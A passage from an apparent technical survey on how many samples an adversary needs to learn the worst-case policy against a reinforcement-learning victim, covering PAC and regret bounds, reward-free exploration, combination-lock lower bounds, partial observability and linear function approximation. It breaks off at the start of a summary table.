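Here η is a step size, and the minimum replaces the usual maximum. If the adversary tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers η suitably (for example to 1/n at the nth visit to an entry), the table converges to the Q-values of π⁻ in any finite discounted MDP. α̂ is therefore 0 if the accessible set contains the results of training runs of every length. However, this convergence result doesn't show how long the adversary must train before the table is accurate.

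A more useful guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), is that the adversary finds an ε-worst policy with probability at least 1 − δ after a stated number of samples. This guarantee implies that α̂ is at most ε, also with probability at least 1 − δ.

The third meaning is low regret while learning. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, measure a learner's regret against the best policy in the MDP. An adversary measures it against the worst, so if it uses policies π₁ to π_K in K episodes, its regret is

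Regret(K) = Σₜ ( V^{πₜ} − V⁻ )

Regret matters to an adversary that experiments on its real target, because the target loses less during episodes of harmless exploration. An adversary that practises on its own copy of the environment only cares about its final policy. Low regret also leads to an ε-worst policy, because if the adversary picks one of its K policies at random, the expected gap to V⁻ is Regret(K)/K.

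### The same guarantees for minimising

Suppose an algorithm has a guarantee for maximising reward. An adversary can flip the sign of every reward before the algorithm receives it. The algorithm then gets exactly the data it would get in the MDP with reward −r, so its guarantee for that MDP applies. A policy within ε of the best one in that MDP is an ε-worst policy in the original. This holds for all three kinds of guarantee, and the adversary doesn't need to understand how the algorithm works.

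Most theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, which rules out −r. If every episode has exactly H steps, the filter can report 1 − r instead, as explained earlier.

This also settles whether minimising is harder than maximising. Take the class of all MDPs with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1. Let N_max be the smallest number of episodes with which some algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ in every MDP of the class, and let N_min be the same number for ε-worst policies. Replacing r by 1 − r turns each MDP in the class into another MDP in the class, and doing it twice restores the original. The filter therefore turns an algorithm that maximises with N_max episodes into one that minimises with N_max episodes, so N_min ≤ N_max. It also turns a minimising algorithm into a maximising one, so N_max ≤ N_min. Hence

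N_min = N_max

These numbers are called minimax sample complexities because each is the number of samples the best algorithm needs in the environment that is hardest for it. They are exactly equal, not just equal up to a constant, and a lower bound on one is also a lower bound on the other. Across the whole class of environments, no algorithm can learn the worst-case policy with fewer samples than the optimal policy requires.

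The same argument works for discounted processes that never end, but not for classes where replacing the reward r with 1 − r can produce a process outside the class. For example, if a class allows only one state to have a non-zero reward, the replacement gives almost every state a non-zero reward.

### How many simulator queries are needed

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analysed the most direct way to use a simulator. The learner queries every pair of state and action n times, counts how often each next state comes up, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and solves the resulting MDP. An adversary would solve it with a minimum. To estimate every Q-value to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the total number of queries has to be of the order of

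SA log(SA/δ) / [ (1 − γ)³ ε² ]

SA is the number of state-action pairs to try. Halving ε quadruples the interaction needed, as usual when averaging random samples. The failure probability δ appears only inside the logarithm, so lowering it takes little extra interaction.

With rewards between 0 and 1, values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so estimating the average value of the next state from n samples gives an error of about 1/(1 − γ) divided by √n. These errors build up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, giving a total error of about 1/(1 − γ)² divided by √n. The number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy therefore grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), which was the best known result before 2012. Azar and colleagues reduced the fourth power to a cube by noticing that the next step can't be highly uncertain all the time, because the variances of the single steps add up, with discounting,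 to the variance of the total return, which is at most 1/(1 − γ)².

Accurate Q-values don't guarantee an equally good policy. If each estimate is off by up to ε, an adversary that takes the action with the lowest estimate can end up as much as 2ε/(1 − γ) above V⁻, which is 20ε at γ = 0.9. Later work showed that the same number of queries is also enough to find a good policy, at first only for small ε or with extra logarithmic factors. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) prove that the simple method finds an ε-optimal policy with that many queries, up to a constant factor, for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ).

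Such proofs are difficult because the estimated values depend on the same samples as the estimated probabilities. A common way to separate them is to replace one state's value with a fixed number and check a fine grid of such numbers, but every grid point adds to the logarithm. Zurek and Chen found that a certain error rises steadily with this number, so they only have to check two endpoints.

They also prove a matching lower bound for learners that decide in advance how often to query each pair. Azar and colleagues had claimed a lower bound of this order for all learners, but according to Zurek and Chen, the proof in the 2013 version has gaps. For learners that choose each query based on earlier answers, the known lower bound has log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ), so an adaptive adversary might need slightly fewer queries.

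The 10 by 10 grid from the lava experiment has 100 cells and five moves. Take γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula gives

500 × 9.2 / (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 460 million queries

This figure shows how the number of queries scales. It isn't a forecast, because the formula omits a constant. Zurek and Chen state the constants in their bounds. With those included, about 820 billion queries are certainly enough for any MDP of this size, and a learner that fixes its queries in advance needs at least about 5,100 for some of these MDPs. The two bounds match "up to constants", but the constants differ by a factor of nearly 100 million.

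Ratios are more reliable. Halving ε takes four times as many queries. Raising γ to 0.99 takes about a thousand times as many at the same ε, but only ten times as many if ε stays at 1% of the largest return. The grid is also far easier to learn than the formula suggests, because its moves aren't random. An adversary that knew this could try each of the 500 pairs once and then compute π⁻ exactly.

### How many episodes are needed

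For learners without a simulator, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that some environments require, on average, at least

(1/3456) × SAH³ log(1/δ) / ε² episodes

In these environments, the agent can first wait, up to a time limit. It then moves down a tree to one of many end points and takes an action there. This leads to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or a bad state, which gives no reward. The two states are equally likely, except that one combination of time, end point and action makes the good state slightly more likely.

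The number of combinations of step, state and action is proportional to HSA. The good state gives reward for a number of steps proportional to H, so a difference of ε in value corresponds to a difference of about ε/H in probability. Detecting such a small difference takes about H²/ε² trials, as with a slightly unfair coin. Multiplying by the number of combinations gives the factor of H³ in the lower bound. If the transitions can't depend on the step within the episode, the combinations no longer include the step, and the same argument gives a lower bound with H² instead.

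Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one that bounded the damage of observation attacks, give an algorithm that matches the lower bound with H³ up to logarithms. Its regret after K episodes is of the order of √(SAH³K). Dividing by K and setting the result equal to ε gives

K ≈ SAH³/ε² episodes

Earlier algorithms reached this rate only after a long warm-up. One needed around S³AH³ episodes of warm-up, or about 40 billion on the grid with H = 20. The new result has no warm-up and holds for every ε up to H. On the same grid, with ε at 1% of the largest possible total reward, the leading term is 100 million episodes.

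Papers on regret define T differently. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the lower bound as √(H²SAT), where T is the number of single steps. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues give it as √(H³SAT), where T is the number of episodes. The two bounds agree because each episode has H steps.

SAH³/ε² episodes amount to SAH⁴/ε² single steps, and Zhang and colleagues point out that even a learner with a simulator can't improve on that order in the hardest environments. A simulator lets the adversary sample any state without having to reach it first, but an adversary that plays episodes can mostly ignore the states that no policy is likely to reach, because they have little effect on the value from the start. It still has to explore carefully, because random moves may take exponentially long to reach a distant state that a good explorer reaches quickly.

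### Optimism when the aim is low reward

Efficient algorithms often explore optimistically, treating whatever is uncertain as if it were as good as the data allow. For an adversary, low reward is good, so it assumes that untried actions yield little. When it tries one, it learns either that the action does damage or that the reward is high and the action should be avoided.

In the two-state example, the lowest reward is −1 and γ is 0.9, so no action can be worth less than −10. An optimistic adversary that knows this starts with −10 as its estimate for every action. Suppose it begins in s0 and tries "safe". It receives 1 and raises its estimate for "safe" to 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. "Go" is still at −10, so it tries "go" next and raises that estimate to −7. In s1 it might try "back", which returns it to s0, and it raises the estimate for "back" to 0.9 × (−8) = −7.2. "Safe" still has the lower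 estimate in s0, so the adversary tries it again and raises its estimate to 1 + 0.9 × (−8) = −6.2. Now "go" has the lower estimate, so the adversary returns to s1 and tries "stay", whose estimate remains at −10. After six steps it has found the worst-case policy, "go, stay".

An adversary that assumed untried actions give high rewards would explore too little. If it assumed the maximum reward of 2 per step, it would value an untried action at 20. Once it had tried "safe", which is worth 10 if repeated forever, it would never try "go".

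When transitions are random, one trial isn't enough, and the adversary subtracts an allowance for error from each estimate. A simple version, for step h of an episode, is

L_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ T̂(s′ | s, a) L_{h+1}(s′) − b

where T̂ contains the observed frequencies, L_{h+1}(s′) is the lowest estimate in s′ at the next step, and the allowance b is about H/√n after n trials, apart from a logarithm. With high probability these estimates are never above the true minimum. The adversary's regret in an episode is therefore at most of the order of the sum of the allowances along its path. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, and KH steps in K episodes. The sum of 1/√n over all these steps is largest if the visits are spread evenly, and is then at most 2√(SAH × KH). Multiplying by H gives a regret of about 2H²√(SAK). That is only √H worse than the optimal rate, and more careful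 allowances can remove the difference.

Changing the sign of the rewards can affect exploration. Programmers often initialise a Q-table to zero. If all rewards are positive, zero is a pessimistic estimate for a maximiser, which may settle on the first action it tries, but an optimistic one for a minimiser, which therefore favours untried actions. If all rewards are negative, the effects are reversed.

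Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) apply this idea in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* to an environment that an agent and an adversary influence together. In each episode, they choose the adversary's policy using the lowest return possible under any model consistent with the data, with a penalty term for safety constraints. They call this estimate pessimistic from the agent's point of view, but it is optimistic for the adversary. They prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. However, that regret measures how well the agent performs against its worst opponent, so the result doesn't guarantee that the adversary learns a worst-case policy. Their bound also contains factors raised to the power H, so it can be very large for long episodes.

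### Environments where one policy is easy to find and the other is hard

N_min and N_max are equal, but each describes the hardest environments for its own task, and these environments can differ. In the environments of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, the best policy is hard to find because it depends on one special combination. Any policy that avoids this combination is a worst-case policy, so an adversary that picks a combination at random will almost certainly have an ε-worst policy without learning anything. Replacing r by 1 − r makes the special combination the most harmful one, so the worst-case policy becomes hard to find and nearly any policy is close to the best.

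An adversary may have an ε-worst policy without being able to tell. The lower bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues holds even for a version of the environment with no special combination, where every policy is both best and worst. A reliable algorithm still needs all those episodes there to make sure that no combination differs from the others.

Zhang and colleagues give regret bounds that reflect how hard a particular environment is. One depends on the value of the best policy and another, for learners that pay costs, on the lowest achievable cost c*:

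Regret(K) ≲ √(SAH²Kc*) + SAH²

Neither bound implies the other. The victim's reward is the adversary's cost, so c* is V⁻. If some policy earns the victim nothing, then V⁻ is 0 and the first term vanishes. Up to logarithmic factors, the adversary's regret then stays below SAH² however many episodes it plays. If the best policy in the same environment earns H/2, the leading term of a maximiser's bound still grows with √K. In an environment where the best policy earns the full H and the worst earns H/2, the maximiser has the better bound.

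The same asymmetry appears when learners care about the average reward per step. Zurek and Chen show that the number of simulator samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy is then proportional to one plus the span. The span is the largest difference between two starting states in the total reward an optimal learner collects. In the two-state example, starting in s0 instead of s1 is worth 1 under the best policy and 3 under the worst. After rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, the spans are 1/3 and 1, so the bound is 1.5 times as large for the worst-case policy. Zurek and Chen also give a bound based on the diameter, which is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the quickest route. This bound is the same for both policies because the diameter doesn't depend on rewards.

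### One dataset for the best and the worst policy

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies how well a learner can explore without seeing rewards. In the exploration phase, the learner plays episodes and records states and actions. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to compute a good policy from the recorded data. The data must be good enough for any reward function, including one chosen by an opponent. An adversary can therefore explore first and supply −r, or 1 − r, afterwards.

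For each state and each step of the episode, the algorithm uses an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. An ordinary learning algorithm then finds policies that reach that state at that step as often as possible. Finally, the learner plays a random mixture of all these policies and records what happens.

Some states are so hard to reach that no policy could gather enough data about them. The algorithm ignores a state at a given step if every policy reaches it with probability below ε/(2SH²). At most H rewards can depend on what happens in such a state, and there are SH combinations of state and step, so ignoring them changes the value by at most

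SH × H × ε/(2SH²) = ε/2

Jin and colleagues prove that about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes are enough when ε is small, and that at least about S²AH²/ε² are necessary. Later work lowered the upper bound to S²AH³/ε². For a learner with one known reward function, the number of episodes scales with S instead of S².

The extra factor S arises because the learner doesn't know the reward function in advance. If it did, it would only have to estimate one number for each action, the average value of the next state, and the error after n samples would be proportional to 1/√n. To handle every possible reward function, it has to estimate the whole distribution over S next states. The total error in those S probabilities is proportional to √(S/n), so the learner needs S times as many samples for the same accuracy.

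An adversary doesn't need data that works for every reward function, because it knows in advance that it will only want r or its reverse. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that still explore without seeing rewards but later need policies for only a limited number of reward functions, fixed independently of the data. For small enough ε, about SAH³/ε² episodes suffice for all of these functions together. The same dataset therefore yields both the best and the worst-case policy, with about as many episodes as the hardest single task needs. On the grid, this is 100 million episodes instead of the 10 billion for arbitrary reward functions.

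If someone shares a dataset of this kind so that others can train useful agents, an adversary that knows the reward function can use it to learn the worst-case policy. Data from an ordinary training run are less useful to the adversary because they contain few records of low-reward states.

### Linear environments

All these rates grow with S, which makes them useless when the states are images. The rates for linear MDPs, defined earlier, depend on the dimension d instead. Guarantees for linear MDPs usually require the reward to be linear too, but negating a linear reward leaves it linear, so they also apply to an adversary.

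*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) describes an exploration method for this case. The learner replaces real rewards with a bonus for visiting state-action pairs about which it is still uncertain. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reports that reward-free exploration with linear features takes about d³H⁶ log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, which does not depend on the number of states S. This saves episodes only in large environments. With d = 10 features, H = 20 and five actions, d³H⁶ is smaller than S²AH³ once there are more than about 1,300 states, if the omitted constants are similar. The adversary also needs to know suitable features, and perhaps nobody has written them down for images.

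### What this means for the attacker's MDP

An adversary that can only disturb a fixed victim has to learn in the attacker's MDP. The rates still apply, but SA becomes the number of pairs of attack state and disturbance, which depends on what the adversary may alter. On the grid:

| What the adversary may alter | Pairs to learn about |
|---|---|
| the victim's actions, without limits | 500 |
| the cell the victim sees, by at most one move | at most 500 |
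| the cell the victim sees, without limits | 10,000 |
| states, observations, actions and three possible rewards | 1,710,000 |

The first row gives the sample complexity of learning π⁻. The leading term is 20 times as high for an adversary that can show the victim any cell, so finding its best attack may take more samples than finding the worst-case policy.

The last row uses the construction with four sub-steps per time step. Its higher discount factor alone multiplies the amount of interaction in the simulator formula by about 57. Part of the increase is artificial, since the formula allows for a reward at every sub-step while the adversary receives one only at every fourth.

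The proof that adversaries can learn optimal attacks from polynomially many samples uses a simulator, but episodic results also remove that need. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* suggests treating each episode as an attack on a new victim with the same policy. An adversary that can start such episodes repeatedly can use an algorithm like that of Zhang and colleagues, which needs no simulator. If the task never ends, the adversary can cut each episode off once discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible.

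An adversary that already knows the victim's policy can work out how the victim would respond to each false observation, so it only has to learn how the environment responds to the victim's actions. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* presents an algorithm that reduces the error in the estimated Q-values of any policy under any reward function. Every reachable policy is a policy in the original environment, so the adversary can use the algorithm's data to estimate the damage of every permitted attack. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the attack with the lowest estimated value is within ε of optimal. The adversary then needs no trial attacks, and it can use the same data against another victim in that environment.

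## When is access to the environment not enough?

The polynomial rates for learning π⁻ apply to an adversary that explores deliberately, starts over after each episode, sees states and rewards, and faces an environment small or regular enough to learn. Real adversaries often lack at least one of these advantages. Depending on which one is missing, finding the worst-case policy can take exponentially many trials, or may be impossible however many trials the adversary runs.

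### A lock with 20 presses

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent presses one of two buttons at each step. One sequence of 20 presses gives the agent a reward of −1, and any departure from it gives 0 for the whole episode. V⁻ is therefore −1, but an adversary that never finds the sequence is left with a policy worth 0, the same as the best policy.

An adversary that presses buttons at random finds the sequence with probability 1/2²⁰ in each episode, so it needs 1,048,576 episodes on average. After 10,000 episodes, its chance of having seen the bad outcome is just under 1%.

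An adversary that sees the state needs far fewer episodes than random play if it tries every action in every state. The state consists of the step number and whether the agent is still on the path, so there are 20 states on the path and 19 off it. With two actions in each state, that makes 78 state-action pairs. Because the transitions are deterministic, the adversary can return to any state it has visited and try a new action there. Each episode therefore tests at least one new pair, so 78 episodes are enough. With 40 presses instead of 20, random play needs about 1.1 trillion episodes on average, while trying every pair takes at most 158.

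Researchers call this environment a combination lock, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to Koenig and Simmons. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses it to show a weakness of ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner takes the action that currently looks best but acts at random a fixed fraction of the time. (Here ε is that fraction, not an accuracy.) This method works acceptably for single decisions, but in the lock its regret grows exponentially with the length of the episode, because the learner has to guess the whole sequence of presses in a single attempt.

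If the learner's Q-table starts at zero, no entry changes until the learner happens to press the whole sequence. Until then, all actions have the same estimated value, so ε-greedy exploration presses each button with probability 1/2, as *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

The worst-case policy is even harder to learn if the agent also loses 0.01 for every step it spends off the path. The full sequence still does the most damage, but an adversary that hasn't found it will prefer to press the wrong button as early as possible. If it acts at random 10% of the time and otherwise presses the wrong button, it presses the right one with probability 5% at each step and completes the sequence in about one episode in 10²⁶. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) proves an exponential lower bound of this kind, and notes that the behaviour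 of ε-greedy exploration in its example depends on the default values of untried actions.

Default values can matter more than the amount of randomness. Suppose the final reward of every episode in the original lock is raised by 1, so that the secret sequence gives 0 and all others give 1. The ranking of policies stays the same, but a table of zeros is now optimistic for the adversary. An adversary that always takes the action with the lowest estimate, and fully replaces each old estimate with the new one, finds the sequence within 59 episodes without any random actions. This is because each failed episode raises at least one entry from 0 to 1. The entries for the 20 correct presses never rise, and there are only 58 other entries, so at most 58 episodes can fail.

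### When failing early is the worst outcome

The lock becomes easy for the adversary if the agent instead receives 1 for each right press and nothing once it is off the path. The best policy earns 20, and the worst presses the wrong button at the start and earns 0. An adversary learns which button that is in at most two episodes. Even random play earns just under 1 on average, which is close to V⁻.

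Balancing tasks are similar, because random movements soon make the agent fall. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structural properties of MDPs that limit how many samples Q-learning with random exploration needs, and connects them to standard test environments. An adversary in an environment with these properties may do well without deliberate exploration.

However, in the movement tasks described at the start, moving steadily away from the goal is far worse than stopping. An adversary whose random exploration mostly leads to falling or standing still could settle on a policy that does one of these, with a value far above V⁻.

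### Steps that can't be undone

Episodes let an adversary recover from its mistakes. An adversary that experiments on a live system may have only one long run. Suppose this run starts in a room with two doors, neither of which leads back. Behind one door the victim loses 1 at every step, and behind the other it loses nothing. If the adversary cannot tell which door is which, it chooses the harmless one half the time, and nothing it learns afterwards can help. With episodes, it could try both doors.

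Theorems about learning in a single run usually exclude transitions that cannot be undone. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) states that non-trivial regret bounds require some restriction on how the states connect. The usual restriction is a finite diameter D, which rules out permanent traps.

The best-known algorithm for this setting is UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010. It explores optimistically, by keeping all models that are consistent with the data and planning for the one most favourable to the learner. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give a bound on its expected regret after T steps of

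34 r_max D √(ΓSAT ln(3T²)) + 1/3

where Γ is the largest number of states that one step can lead to, and rewards lie between 0 and r_max. Divided by T, this goes to zero, so the victim's average reward approaches the lowest possible long-run average.

The guarantee can take many steps to become useful. In the two-state example, each state is one step from the other, so D = 1. With all rewards shifted to be non-negative, the bound falls below the trivial limit r_max T only after about 113,000 steps.

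A small diameter doesn't make random exploration efficient either. In a modified lock, a wrong press sends the agent back to the start, as does any press after the end of the sequence. The diameter of this lock is 20, but random presses take 2,097,150 steps on average to reach the end. They do reach it eventually, because the diameter is finite. According to *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), the diameter is finite exactly when every policy that gives all actions a positive probability keeps returning to every state.

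### States that may not be reachable

An adversary may also waste time on states that it can't reach. Fruit and colleagues use a simulated taxi with 500 states, 100 of which are combinations of positions that never occur in a real run. UCRL2 treats states it has never seen as highly rewarding and keeps trying to reach them, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Their algorithm, TUCRL, disregards a possible transition after it has tried the relevant action more than about √(t/SA) times without seeing it, where t is the number of steps so far, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. Its regret then depends on the diameter of the part of the environment that it can reach.

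An adversary that gives up on a transition may never find the worst-case policy. Suppose it can either make the victim lose 1/2 per step in its current state or try a door that opens with an unknown probability p. If the door opens, the victim loses 1 per step from then on. An adversary that soon stops trying will miss a door that opens rarely, but one that keeps trying wastes steps if p is zero. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both learn within a time polynomial in 1/p whenever p is positive and keep its regret logarithmic when p is zero. TUCRL does not achieve logarithmic regret.

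None of this helps with the two doors. TUCRL has to start in a state to which it can always return, and Fruit and colleagues leave other starting states as an open problem. *REGAL* (2012) and *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) cover "weakly communicating" processes, which can have infinite diameter. However, under every policy in such a process, the agent eventually enters one connected region and stays there, so no single decision can shut it out of that region.

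### When the adversary can't see the state

Systematic exploration works on the original lock because the adversary sees immediately when a press takes it off the path. If every step looks the same until the final reward, a failed episode rules out only one sequence. Trying all sequences in turn then takes about 524,000 episodes on average, which is still half as many as random play needs. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) uses this version of the lock to show that, with A actions, any algorithm may need A^Ω(H) episodes, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to H. An adversary that can override a victim's controls but can't observe the environment could face this problem.

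Even a poor sensor can help the adversary enormously. Suppose a light comes on after each press with probability 55% if the agent is on the path and 45% if it isn't. The adversary can then find the right buttons one at a time. To find the next one, it replays the presses it already knows, tries one button, and repeats this 700 times. If the light comes on after that last press in more than half of the trials, the button is probably right. Otherwise, the other button probably is. About 14,000 episodes are enough to find the whole sequence with probability above 90%.

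Liu and colleagues call such a process weakly revealing. In the simplest case, their condition is that the matrix listing the probability of each observation in each state has a smallest singular value, α, above zero. The adversary could then tell any two different mixtures of states apart with enough observations. The lock with a light has α = 0.1, and the lock without one has α = 0.

Their algorithm keeps every model under which the data are almost as likely as under the best-fitting one, and follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable of these. In weakly revealing processes, it learns in a number of episodes that is polynomial in 1/α, H and the numbers of states, actions and observations. Some growth with 1/α is unavoidable, and *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) strengthens the lower bounds. If identifying the state takes a run of m observations, the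 learner may need A^(m−1) episodes. With two buttons and a delay of ten observations, that factor is 512.

### Learning from few samples can still take too much computation

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues uses data efficiently but not computation. Even if an adversary knows a partially observed process completely, its planning problem is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists expect such problems to need exponential time in the worst case. Finding the best policy without memory is still NP-hard.

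The problem is easier if observations nearly identify the state. For this case, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) bounds both the computation and the number of samples needed. The bounds depend on the amount of noise in the observations (q), the number of possible observations (X), the number of actions (A) and a number L that the learner chooses. The learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most (8q)^(L/3) times a polynomial factor, and the time and number of samples grow like (XA/q)^O(L). At q = 0.01, raising L by 3 divides the error bound by 12.5 but multiplies the time and samples by a power of XA/q. If q is 1/8 or more, the error bound is too weak to guarantee anything.

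An adversary might also know that it faces one of several environments without knowing which. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) shows that, for some classes of partially observed processes with a fixed number of steps, planning remains tractable despite this extra uncertainty. Whether an adversary can learn therefore depends in practice on how much its observations reveal, and not only on whether states are hidden.

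### When the adversary can't see the reward

An adversary that sees states and actions but no rewards can learn the transitions perfectly and still be unable to identify π⁻. The data look the same whether the reward is r or −r, and the worst policy under r is the best under −r. Whatever policy π the adversary chooses, its gaps to the minimum in these two cases add up to a constant:

(V^π_r − V⁻_r) + (V^π_{−r} − V⁻_{−r}) = V⁺_r − V⁻_r

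where V⁺ is the value of the best policy. In at least one of the two cases, the adversary therefore misses the minimum by at least half the difference between the best and worst values. In the two-state example, starting from s0, that is about 8.8 out of 17.5. Further exploration can't reduce it.

A description of the reward removes this obstacle, even if the adversary receives it only after a phase of reward-free exploration. The description can be approximate. If it is wrong by at most b per step, the policy that is worst according to the description has a true value at most 2bH above V⁻. With H = 20 and b = 0.01, that gap is at most 0.4.

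A description can't make up for missing data, though. After 10,000 random episodes in the lock, the adversary has probably never reached the end of the path. Even if someone then told it that the last state on the path is the harmful one, it wouldn't know how to get there.

### Large state spaces need the right structure

In a large environment the adversary can't visit every state, so it has to generalise. A common approach is to give each state-action pair d known features and assume that Q-values are weighted sums of them. The adversary then needs to learn d weights instead of one Q-value for every pair.

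For an adversary, the weakest assumption of this kind is that the Q-function of π⁻ is linear in the features, but this isn't enough. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that even with a simulator, a learner may need a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H. The proof is for the best policy, but flipping the sign of the rewards turns the best policy into the worst and keeps the Q-function linear, so the result also holds for π⁻.

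The construction gives every state a huge number of actions with almost perpendicular feature vectors, which is possible because the number of such vectors can grow exponentially with their dimension d. In each state, one secret action is better than the others, and its feature vector also contains the unknown weights. At the last step, its advantage is exponentially small, and random rewards hide it. The advantage grows towards the start of the episode, but only for a learner that also chooses well later. So the learner must either guess one action among exponentially many or measure an exponentially small difference.

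This difficulty requires randomness. Weisz and colleagues point out that in a fully deterministic MDP with d features, an algorithm by Wen and Van Roy acts suboptimally at most d times. In Weisz and colleagues' example, only the final rewards are random. For the general case, they give an algorithm whose query count includes a factor of d^(H+1), where H is the number of steps. With ten features and 20 steps, that factor is 10²¹.

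If the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features, known algorithms with access to a simulator need only polynomially many queries and polynomial computing time. If the features are slightly wrong, these algorithms can still find a policy whose error is roughly √d times the error in the features. Reducing the policy's error to the size of the feature error again takes exponentially many queries. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) finds that the problem is computationally hard when only some policies have linear Q-functions.

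### Two advances in 2026

Until recently, no computationally efficient algorithm was known for learning without a simulator, even when every policy has a linear Q-function. Learning is difficult in this setting because the learner measures the total reward that follows an action under its current policy, and the measurement goes out of date when the policy changes. A simulator would let the learner return to the same state and measure again, but without one it may never see that state again in a large environment with random starting states.

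*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) solves this problem for deterministic transitions. Its algorithm stops changing its policy in states it has explored well. In each episode, it finds the last step at which it took a poorly explored action and records only the total reward from that step on. The record stays valid because the policy no longer changes in the states that follow. The starting states and rewards may be random. The regret after T episodes is on the order of √(d²H⁶T), which doesn't depend on the number of states.

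*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for deterministic transitions under a different condition, linear Bellman completeness. The condition requires that, for any linear function of the next step's features, the expected value of its maximum over actions is linear in the current features. The algorithm builds a small set of policies whose features span all the directions the learner needs, then uses data from these policies to plan. When transitions are random, polynomially many samples are still enough, but the known algorithms either require intractable computation or add restrictions, such as a small number of actions.

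Bellman completeness also works for an adversary that minimises, because the minimum of a function f is the negative of the maximum of −f. But *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a single function to the class can break it, so an adversary can't make the assumption safer by including more features.

### Features that suit the best policy may not suit the worst

The assumption about a single policy, unlike the other two, isn't symmetric. Features can represent the Q-function of the best policy exactly and be useless for π⁻. In the two-state example, take the best policy's Q-value as the only feature:

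| State and action | Best policy's Q-value | Worst-case policy's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| s0, safe | about 10.47 | −5.3 |
| s0, go | about 10.53 | −7 |
| s1, back | about 9.47 | −6.3 |
| s1, stay | about 7.53 | −10 |

The best Q-function is trivially linear in this feature, but the second column of values is not a multiple of the first. An adversary that borrows features from a trained victim could have the same problem, because those features may describe how to earn reward well but miss the distinctions that matter for losing it.

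### Searching a class of policies

An adversary can also search directly for the most harmful policy in some class, such as all neural networks of a given shape, without using Q-functions. It needn't assume the class contains π⁻. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) ask whether better access to the environment makes this search feasible.

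A local simulator lets the learner return to any state it has already seen. Resets to an exploratory distribution start some runs in states spread widely over the environment. Neither kind of access is enough by itself to find a policy close to the best in a general class from a reasonable number of samples. For the local simulator, this holds even if the class contains an optimal policy. The ability to return to earlier states is therefore not enough for an adversary, even if its class contains π⁻.

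Both kinds of access together are enough in Block MDPs if the exploratory distribution covers the environment well. In a Block MDP, the learner sees complex observations, such as images, but each observation identifies one of a small number of underlying states. The algorithm builds a small table-like model that predicts the value of every policy in the class. An adversary with a copy of a video game might have such access if it can save the game and start from a wide range of situations.

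### Deep reinforcement learning has no general guarantee

Most adversaries in experiments train neural networks, and none of the guarantees above covers neural networks in general. The linear results require known features that satisfy exact conditions, but a network's features change during training. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary deep-network features can create misleading confidence, and adds that Bellman completeness can rarely be checked in practice.

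Steier suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether the prediction errors on new data grow with episode length. This can expose unsuitable features, but it wouldn't help an adversary in the lock. Random play there almost always earns 0, so a function that predicts 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly.

The lower bounds don't show that deep reinforcement learning must fail, since they describe the hardest environments in a class. Ke and colleagues note that many standard control tasks have random starts but deterministic dynamics, as do Atari games under some settings, so these tasks meet one condition of the 2026 results. We lack evidence that suitable features exist and that the adversary has them. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies on how hard it is to learn the optimal attack with limited algorithms or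 computing power, and gives this difficulty as one reason to prepare victims for weaker attacks too.

### Conditions and guarantees

The table assumes a fixed reward function and, unless it says otherwise, a finite environment whose states and rewards the adversary can see.

| What the adversary has | What the theory guarantees | What can fail |
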